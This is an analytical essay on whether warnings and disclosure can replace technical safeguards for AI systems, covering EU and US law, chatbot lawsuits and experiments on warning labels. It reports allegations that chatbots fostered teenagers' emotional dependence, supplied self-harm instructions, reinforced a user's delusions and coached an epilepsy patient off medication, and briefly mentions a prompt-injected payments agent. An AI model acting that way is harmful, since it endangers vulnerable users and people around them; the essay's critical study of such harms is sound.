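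The qualifications weaken the list more than the missing ranking does. As written, "technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost, but (a) accepts "elimination or reduction", so a provider that has reduced a risk slightly can argue about how much more reduction was required. "Where appropriate" gives the provider more discretion in (b), since it can decide that a safeguard would slow the service too much. In (c), the phrase applies only to training, so information is the only item on the list that a provider owes without qualification, although engineers rank it last.

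Suppose the software is unreliable for applicants who have recently moved from abroad, because the training data include few of them. If the provider cannot obtain better data, it may have no feasible way to reduce the risk through design. It could add a safeguard by making the software send these applications to a clerk, but it might decide that this isn't appropriate for a product sold on its speed. The provider would then only warn the lender in the manual. A regulator could object that the safeguard was appropriate or that the remaining risk was unacceptable, but could not cite a rule that safeguards always come before information.

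Article 9(5) thus prevents information from replacing a safer design that the provider could build. It is much less clear on whether information can replace a safeguard.

### Instructions that let someone act

The information required under (c) goes beyond a warning label. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, which is partly a design requirement. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the logs.

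For the credit-scoring software, a useful instruction might be: "Scores are unreliable for applicants with less than six months of credit history. Use the filter on the review screen to send them to a clerk." A lender that reads this knows when the software fails and has a control to deal with it. The sentence "AI can make mistakes" is true, but a clerk who reads it still doesn't know which of the day's 1,000 scores to check.

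The recipients also have different duties. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so a lender that ignores the filter may break the law. Consumers have no such duty to heed a warning at the bottom of a chat window, and the provider can't assume they will.

Article 13 addresses deployers, so it gives a loan applicant no right to see the manual. Article 26 requires deployers of the systems listed in Annex III to tell people when such a system is used to make or help make decisions about them. The applicant learns that software is involved, but the lender still has the means to correct it.

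### Where disclosure is the main duty

Article 50 of the AI Act relies mainly on information. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers many systems that are not high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. Companies that publish deepfakes (realistic artificial images, audio or video) must disclose that the content is artificial. The exceptions are mainly for law enforcement.

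Disclosure suits these cases because much of the harm is deception. A person who thinks she is writing to a human clerk is no longer deceived about that once she learns it is a chatbot. Disclosure works less well for emotion recognition. A job candidate who is told that software is reading his mood can object only by leaving the interview, and he may need the job. The legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, instead of relying on disclosure there.

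Article 50 also requires a technical control on the product, though the purpose of that control is still to inform. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add it.

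A lonely teenager who uses a companion chatbot for friendship or romance may know that it is a program and still depend on it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, therefore combines notices with measures that don't rely on the user. Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors.

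China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft went considerably further than California on technical measures. Providers would have to detect signs of extreme emotion and dependence and intervene. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or inducing dependence.

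| Rule | What people are told | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | That they are dealing with AI, unless obvious | Build the notice into the system |
| EU, generated content | That a deepfake is artificial | Mark output so that software can detect it |
| EU, emotion recognition | That the system is operating | Nothing more under Article 50 |
| California, companion chatbots | That it is AI, if they could be misled, with a reminder at least every three hours for known minors | Maintain a self-harm protocol and limit sexual content for minors |
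| China, draft of December 2025 | That it is AI, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use | Detect distress, hand over to a human, provide a mode for minors and stop when the user asks to leave |

A 15-year-old who chats for six hours would get two reminders under the Californian rule if the operator knows his age. If it doesn't, he gets none of the protections reserved for minors. The self-harm protocol applies to every user, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Chinese draft relied more on intervention, but this puts users' privacy at risk. A provider can detect despair only by analysing intimate conversations, and a mistaken alarm might reveal them to a parent whom the user fears.

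### Europe's liability directive

Safety rules apply before a product reaches the market, and liability rules determine who pays afterwards. In 2024, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) to replace the EU's earlier liability rules for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof that they were careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's own device or on the provider's servers, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

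According to Recital 31, in the directive's explanatory introduction, a warning cannot be considered sufficient to make an "otherwise defective" product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The test of a defect is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts should also take account of foreseeable misuse, including a user's lapse of concentration and the behaviour of children.

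Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties by themselves, and the words "otherwise defective" leave some room for argument. A court assessing a product must consider its presentation, including its instructions. People expect a kitchen knife to cut, but a clear label can affect what they expect from a less familiar product. A provider might therefore argue that nobody is entitled to expect reliable medical advice from a chatbot that carries a prominent notice. The recital makes that argument hard to win if the notice is the provider's only precaution, but a court may still consider the notice as one factor among several.

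Under a second recital, a company that builds a product that can come to behave in unexpected ways should still be liable for any harm that results. Disclosing that nobody can predict what a language model will do would therefore not be a defence for its developer.

The directive also makes defects easier for claimants to prove. Courts should presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that it must disclose, or if its product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements, such as a legal duty to keep logs. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. Once Article 9(5)(a) of the AI Act applies, a provider that ignored it could thus face both a fine from the regulator and a presumption of defect in favour of anyone the system injures.

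The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. Purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself, so the €900 that the payments agent sends to a stranger is probably excluded. But if the same agent deleted the customer's family photographs while tidying her inbox, she could claim the cost of restoring them.

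It is also unclear whether the directive covers harmful advice from a chatbot, and European courts will have to decide. The directive does not treat information as a product, and it excludes the contents of media files and e-books. A provider could argue that the advice is information, and a claimant could answer that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

Warnings may still affect compensation, because a court can reduce it if the injured person was also at fault. A customer who ignored a clear instruction might recover less. But a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the customer in the terms of use, and its liability does not shrink because a third party helped to cause the damage. The third-party rule matters for prompt injection, which always involves a third party.

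### American courts on warnings and safer designs

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises it in volumes called Restatements. These are not binding unless a court adopts them, but courts often do.

Under a comment in the Restatement (Second) of 1965, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they follow the warning is not defective. On a strict reading, a good enough label can excuse a dangerous design even if the manufacturer knows that many users will ignore it.

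The Restatement (Third) of 1998 rejects that position. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The reasons resemble those in the machinery standard. Warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or have too little motive to follow them. If no reasonable alternative exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

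The Restatement (Third) requires a claimant to show that an alternative design was reasonable, considering its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. The AI Act appears to go further and demand every feasible design measure. The Restatement's test resembles "as low as reasonably practicable" in British law, but a manufacturer can refuse a measure without showing that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

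Two cases show how much the choice of rule can matter. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim despite a label on the tyre warning against it. The tyre exploded and injured him. Competitors had already adopted a stronger design for the edge of the tyre, and the Texas Supreme Court followed the new Restatement and upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), a man removed the guards from a saw despite several warnings, and the blade flew off and injured him. A federal appeals court applying Maryland law held that the clear warnings were sufficient and ruled for the manufacturer.

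Hood removed a safety device from the product and Martinez did not, but the two rules also rest on different judgements. The Maryland rule reflects the view that users should bear the consequences of ignoring plain advice, while the Texas rule reflects the view that a manufacturer who knows people make a particular mistake should prevent the injury if it can do so at reasonable cost.

California, where most of the important chatbot cases are pending, follows neither Restatement exactly. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), claimants there have been able to show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting this burden considerably helps someone suing an AI company, because the company knows far more about the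 alternatives it rejected.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

No court has yet decided after a full trial whether a warning can excuse the design of an AI chatbot. The case that came closest began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after developing a deep relationship with the company's chatbots. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her unproven allegations that the company had no proper measures to prevent that relationship and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

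Character.AI displayed a notice in its chats that everything the characters said was made up. If the alleged harm was emotional dependence, the notice did not address that harm, since users can become attached to a character they know is fictional.

In May 2025, the judge allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether she decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that it was one, and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says the court treated it as one at the pleading stage, before either side had proved anything. The order explains much of the disagreement, because the judge treated the app as a product so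 far as the claims concerned defects in the app, but not so far as they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Both rulings let the case continue, but neither established that the design was defective or had caused the death.

The parties then agreed to settle "in principle", subject to court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The settlement became public in January 2026, along with those of four other cases against Character.AI and Google, and the terms were not disclosed. By then Character.AI had decided to stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In terms of the three steps, it had moved from information to removing the hazard for that group.

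In October 2026, Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings and said it was looking for a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Liability can deter a company only while it has something to lose, and a family that wins a claim against an insolvent company may collect little. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

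### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependence, gave him instructions for harming himself and lacked adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about known dangers. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their product claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The paper adds that courts have typically treated software as a service.

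In its answer, OpenAI relies partly on what it had told users. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denies that ChatGPT caused the death and attributes the harm to misuse. It points out that, in its terms, it prohibits users from seeking advice about self-harm and tells them not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. It also says that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The chat logs in its filing are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of them.

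OpenAI's argument from its terms of use seems weak as a matter of safety, however the court rules on it. Misuse generally helps a defendant only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that forbids a particular use has evidently foreseen it. Even the manufacturer-friendly comment in the Restatement (Second) assumes that the seller has warned of the danger. A teenager or his parents would not learn from a clause about sources of truth that a long conversation might make his despair worse. OpenAI's separate argument about causation could succeed even if the court found the design defective.

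A California court has coordinated the case with similar ones. The order listed 12 cases when The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published it in June, and there were 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination puts the cases before one judge, Ethan Schulman, but does not decide whether the claims are sound. In early 2026, the court in *Raine* had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, as Mondaq noted. In December, the central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

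If OpenAI's software is only a service, strict product liability does not apply, and the families would have to rely mainly on negligence, which requires them to prove that OpenAI was careless. The new EU directive largely removes the defence that software is a service by treating it as a product however the company supplies it.

One of the newer complaints concerns the choice between guidance and a technical limit. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from seizure medication over about 25 days before she died in February 2026. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, under which users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the guardrail she needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful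 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The argument is that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the evidence for it is the company's own product. OpenAI may reply that copyrighted passages are easier to recognise than dangerous advice, and that a chatbot that couldn't discuss medication would fail many people who ask sensible questions about it. When the suit was reported in October, OpenAI had not yet answered it in court. A spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

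### Harm to people who received no warning

Warnings are least relevant when the victim never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits on behalf of both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one for his mother's (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations are true. A warning to Soelberg about the chatbot would not have given his mother a way to protect herself.

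OpenAI faces similar claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument is somewhat persuasive, since nobody would hold a library liable because a murderer had read its books. It is less so if the claimants can show that the system detected a threat, or should have, and kept helping.

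A ruling on social media suggests how courts may treat claims about design. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the app's content. The distinction between design and content matters because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta expects to win on appeal. Chatbots differ from social media platforms because the company's own system writes the words.

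State governments are using consumer law as well. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The alleged wrong therefore includes what the company told the public about safety. Reassuring safety claims can lead people to take less care, so a company that advertises its product as safe may weaken its own warnings.

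### Proposals in Congress

Two bills introduced in the Senate in the autumn of 2025 would settle some of these questions nationwide. One, the AI LEAD Act from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI could then no longer defend against such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The families would still have to prove that the design was defective and that it caused the harm.

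The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, targets companion chatbots. As introduced, it would require them to tell users at the start of each conversation, and every 30 minutes afterward, that the chatbot is not human. Its sponsors did not trust reminders to protect children, so the bill would also require companies to verify users' ages and would ban them from offering AI companions to minors.

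## What experiments show about warning users

The GUARD Act's reminder that a chatbot is not human can protect users only if it changes what they do. Several steps must succeed before that happens, and researchers have measured some of them far more often than others.

### From a warning to a prevented harm

A warning prevents harm if the user sees it, understands it, believes it and acts on it, and if the action then works. Even if 80% of users get through each of the first four steps, only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) act on the warning.

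A simple model combines the first four steps into one number:

harm avoided = expected harm × share who act × how often the action works.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that thieves would commit 1,000 thefts through the payments agent without any safeguard. A warning persuades 40% of customers to check their payments, and checking stops a theft half the time. The warning would prevent 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200 thefts, leaving 800. A technical block that stops 90% of thefts would leave 100.

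Better wording could not close this gap. Even if every customer obeyed the warning, 500 thefts would remain, because half the checks come too late or miss the fraud. The bank would prevent more thefts by making the checks more effective, for example with the five-minute hold on payments.

The model also assumes that customers who act on the warning face the same risk as everyone else. If they are mostly careful customers who would have caught the theft anyway, the warning prevents fewer than 200 thefts.

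### Labels on ordinary products

Researchers have studied warning labels on cigarettes, alcohol, tools and chemicals for decades. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis, pools 243 results from 66 papers. It expresses each result as a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship.

For labels that ask people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes, the correlation was 0.32 for attention and 0.37 for comprehension, but only 0.22 for judgement and 0.18 for behaviour. For labels on safe use, such as advice to wear gloves, the correlation for behaviour was much higher, at 0.39. If half of all participants behaved safely, a correlation of 0.18 would correspond to about 59% behaving safely in one group and 41% in the other, and a correlation of 0.39 to about 70% and 30%.

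A likely reason for the difference is that putting on gloves is easier than giving up smoking. Advising users to check a chatbot's answers is closer to asking them to give up a habit, even though it sounds like advice on safe use, because checking every answer would take up much of the time they hoped to save.

*Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) describes the methods used in an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 33,243 participants. The analysis counts intentions, such as planning to buy less, as behaviour. Some of its results compare two versions of a label. Of the results, 153 come from laboratory experiments and 30 from field experiments. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the correlations to predict how many accidents a label will prevent.

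Publicity and other people also affect how well warnings work. The correlation rose to 0.49 when a publicity campaign had prepared people for the label, and the influence of other people had a correlation of 0.33. Purmehdi cites an experiment in which another person's silent presence changed how well participants complied. A bank customer reading a notice alone on her phone has neither a publicity campaign nor another person to reinforce it.

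Labels also seem to work better when they name a particular harm. In a meta-analysis of 24 studies on e-cigarettes, warnings about specific health harms generally discouraged vaping more than warnings about addiction, according to UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*. The researchers recommended rotating several warnings.

### What browser users did

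The best evidence on software comes from web browsers, because researchers could observe people outside a laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website. Both browsers have changed since, so the figures don't describe the current versions.

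| Reason for the warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser could not confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's malware warning turned back about 93% of visits, slightly more than the 90% block in the example above. It did well on the last step of the model because nearly all malware warnings were correct and leaving the page avoided the danger. But the browser also kept the page closed until the user chose to continue, which a line of text beside an open page would not have done, so the warning was partly a technical control with an override.

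In an earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, warnings worked much better when they interrupted users. Serge Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. The gap between the two interrupting warnings shows that a warning's design also matters.

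Specific information helped only where people could see it. Chrome put the reason for an identity warning in the main text, and users continued past 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates but 81.8% of those about certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox gave the reason in a second dialog, where it made little difference. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more detail on only 1.6% of identity warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details.

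Repetition probably weakened the warnings. Chrome users dismissed the most common identity warning more often and faster than any other. About half the time they did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as warning fatigue. Dismissing the warnings may also have been a sensible response to false alarms, since an earlier study had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one.

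Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users continued past 8.9%. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so their confidence was misplaced. Chrome let no user continue past an identity warning for some sites that hold important private data, including PayPal.

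### Labels on AI-written arguments

Unlike browser warnings, AI labels often give the reader nothing to do. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

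On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so an effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. People did notice the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed it.

This result is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and the label did not suggest any flaw in the argument, so a reader who judged the argument on its merits had no reason to discount it. In addition, few people had firm views on the policies.

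Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, disclosure had minimal effect on messages tailored to the reader's personality.

Readers may react more strongly to learning that someone is trying to influence them than to learning who wrote the text. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled experiments on such warnings and found that people tended to defend their own views once they received the persuasive message. But on less involving topics, a warning made people agree more with the message's position before they received the message.

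### Warnings on deepfake videos

Many viewers do not disregard a video even when they are warned that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

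The second experiment compared a generic warning that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how many participants thought the official was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a control group that saw a version with the confession obscured. The fake video therefore raised it by about 76 percentage points, and the specific warning removed about half of that increase (39 points). This is a substantial benefit, but the exact share is uncertain because each group had only 34 to 48 people. In the third experiment, the specific warning lowered the figure for the fake video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

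Disbelief in the warning explains only part of the video's remaining influence. Among participants who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45% to 54%, depending on the experiment, still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. In the model's terms, these viewers believed the warning but did not act on it.

Another possible explanation is the fictional setting. People who watch a film will call a character guilty although they know an actor is speaking, and some participants may have answered the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

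*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also reports that warnings had a modest effect, which in one experiment was larger when the speaker seemed highly credible. Participants saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video. A small label on a busy social media page would probably get less attention.

### Disclaimers and doubt in chatbot answers

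Chatbot makers commonly rely on a fixed notice that the system can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this kind of notice for clinical decisions in a randomised trial and concluded that it fails (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*).

Expressing doubt about a particular answer can do more than a general warning. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

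In real use, that benefit depends on whether a chatbot expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten fictional eye emergencies. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient would have learned very little from the disclaimer. Chatbots did better in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, where they almost always responded to highly urgent questions by referring users explicitly or urgently to a professional.

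Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who was not involved in the research. He suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win trust, and that people will then worry less about false medical advice.

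The decline has been uneven. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on low back pain, models included a disclaimer in 82.8% of 250 answers to text questions but in only 28% of 50 answers to questions with images. Three leading models included one in at least 84% of their text answers but in none of their answers to questions with images. The figures depend on the questions, the models and what researchers count as a disclaimer, so 0.97% does not describe every medical conversation.

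### When information reduced mistakes

Informing users has worked in several studies, usually when the information was specific or made checking easier. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2024) reviewed experiments on labels for social media posts that fact-checkers consider inaccurate. The labels reduced belief in the posts and their spread. Readers can see from a label which post to doubt, and they can simply choose not to share it.

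Explanations can also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze themselves. For the payments agent, showing the new bill beside the previous one may therefore help more than a paragraph on the limits of language models.

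Some designs make people think before they rely on the system. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested measures such as asking for the person's own decision before showing the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

Training informs users more thoroughly than a warning does. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, summarises a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions were correct. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped, but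 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to errors in the suggestions.

Doubt alone does not always stop users from accepting false information either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Some of those who relied on the model most hesitated over a false statement and accepted it anyway.

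### The costs of a warning

A warning can also make people reject correct information. Among people who watched the real video in the second deepfake experiment, the generic warning lowered the average rating of the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to 3. It did not make them significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic deepfake warnings.

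How much this matters depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a general notice makes users reject one answer in ten regardless of quality. They reject 5 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. If the chatbot instead flags 60 answers, 40 of them wrong, and users reject half of the flagged answers, they reject 20 wrong answers and only 10 correct ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a general warning can lead users to reject far more correct answers than wrong ones.

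It is less clear how quickly people stop noticing AI warnings. The browser data suggest that frequent warnings become less effective. In the product meta-analysis, warnings tended to be slightly more effective when people saw them more often (a correlation of 0.12), but Purmehdi notes that most studies tested only low frequencies. People who use a chatbot every working day may see the same notice hundreds of times a year.

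A disclaimer might even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts. One participant wrote that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. This reaction is plausible, but the study is weak evidence that it is common. The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect, and participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question evidently did not measure the disclaimer's influence as intended.

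### Why so few studies measure harm

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and measured beliefs, ratings or intentions. For example, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues) tested brief health education on 592 Australian adults and mainly measured whether they intended to ask ChatGPT about health problems. Even the browser study recorded clicks, not infected computers or stolen passwords. Almost none of the research followed people through months of ordinary use, when they get used to both the system and its warnings.

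Laboratory experiments can overstate the effect of a warning, because participants may read it more carefully than they would at home, or understate it, because participants may feel safe and ignore it. In one browser experiment, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past the warning. Language models are harder to study because their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so researchers cannot easily say how much a user should have relied on them.

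Real harm is also so rare that testing a warning directly takes a very large trial. Suppose one customer in 1,000 loses money through the payments agent in six months, and a warning would prevent 20% of those losses, as in the first example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 350,000 customers with the warning and as many without it. Testing a block that prevents 90% of losses would take about 11,000 in each group. Few banks or universities could run the larger trial, which probably helps explain why researchers ask people what they believe or intend instead.

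## The case for informing users instead of controlling the technology

Informing users can be justified even if most warnings prevent little harm, because adults are entitled to take risks that others consider foolish. A bank customer who understands what a payments agent could do with her money may still want one. On this view, a warning succeeds if she understands the risk, whatever she then decides.

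A company can use information about a risk in three ways. It replaces control with information if it could build a safeguard but gives a warning instead. It supplements control if it builds the safeguard and tells users what risk remains. It can also disclose the risk to someone with power over the product, such as a regulator, who can then require controls. Few people object to the last two. Replacing control is harder to justify, and the best argument for it has five premises:

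1. The provider knows the risk and can describe it.
2. The user understands the description.
3. The user can refuse the product or act on what she has learned.
4. Any harm falls on that user.
5. Further technical control is impossible or costs more than it saves.

If all five hold, a provider that imposes the safeguard anyway makes the product worse for the user to protect her from a risk she has knowingly accepted, and nobody else benefits. Respect for her choice then favours informing her of the risk over imposing the safeguard.

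The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who is 90% confident in each, and who treats them as independent, should be only 59% confident that all of them are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If any of them is false, informing users may still be useful, but it cannot replace technical control.

### Consent in medicine

Medicine has the most developed practice of leaving decisions about risk to the person who bears it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders had a 9–10% risk of getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders got stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician thought women told of this risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks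 and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant.

Informing the patient could have helped in this case because the doctor knew the figure, the patient could have understood it, and she had another option. But medicine uses consent in addition to control. Regulators approve drugs before doctors prescribe them, and surgeons remain responsible for careless operations even when the patient has consented.

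The EU's expert group on AI took a similar approach in its 2019 ethics guidelines. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* recounts that the group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, technical robustness and safety, and human agency and oversight. The medical analogy therefore supports telling users more, but gives providers little justification for building fewer safeguards.

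### What the provider can describe

A provider usually knows more about a product's risks than anyone else, so it is best placed to describe them. It has run the tests and can see failures across all its customers, while each customer sees only her own account.

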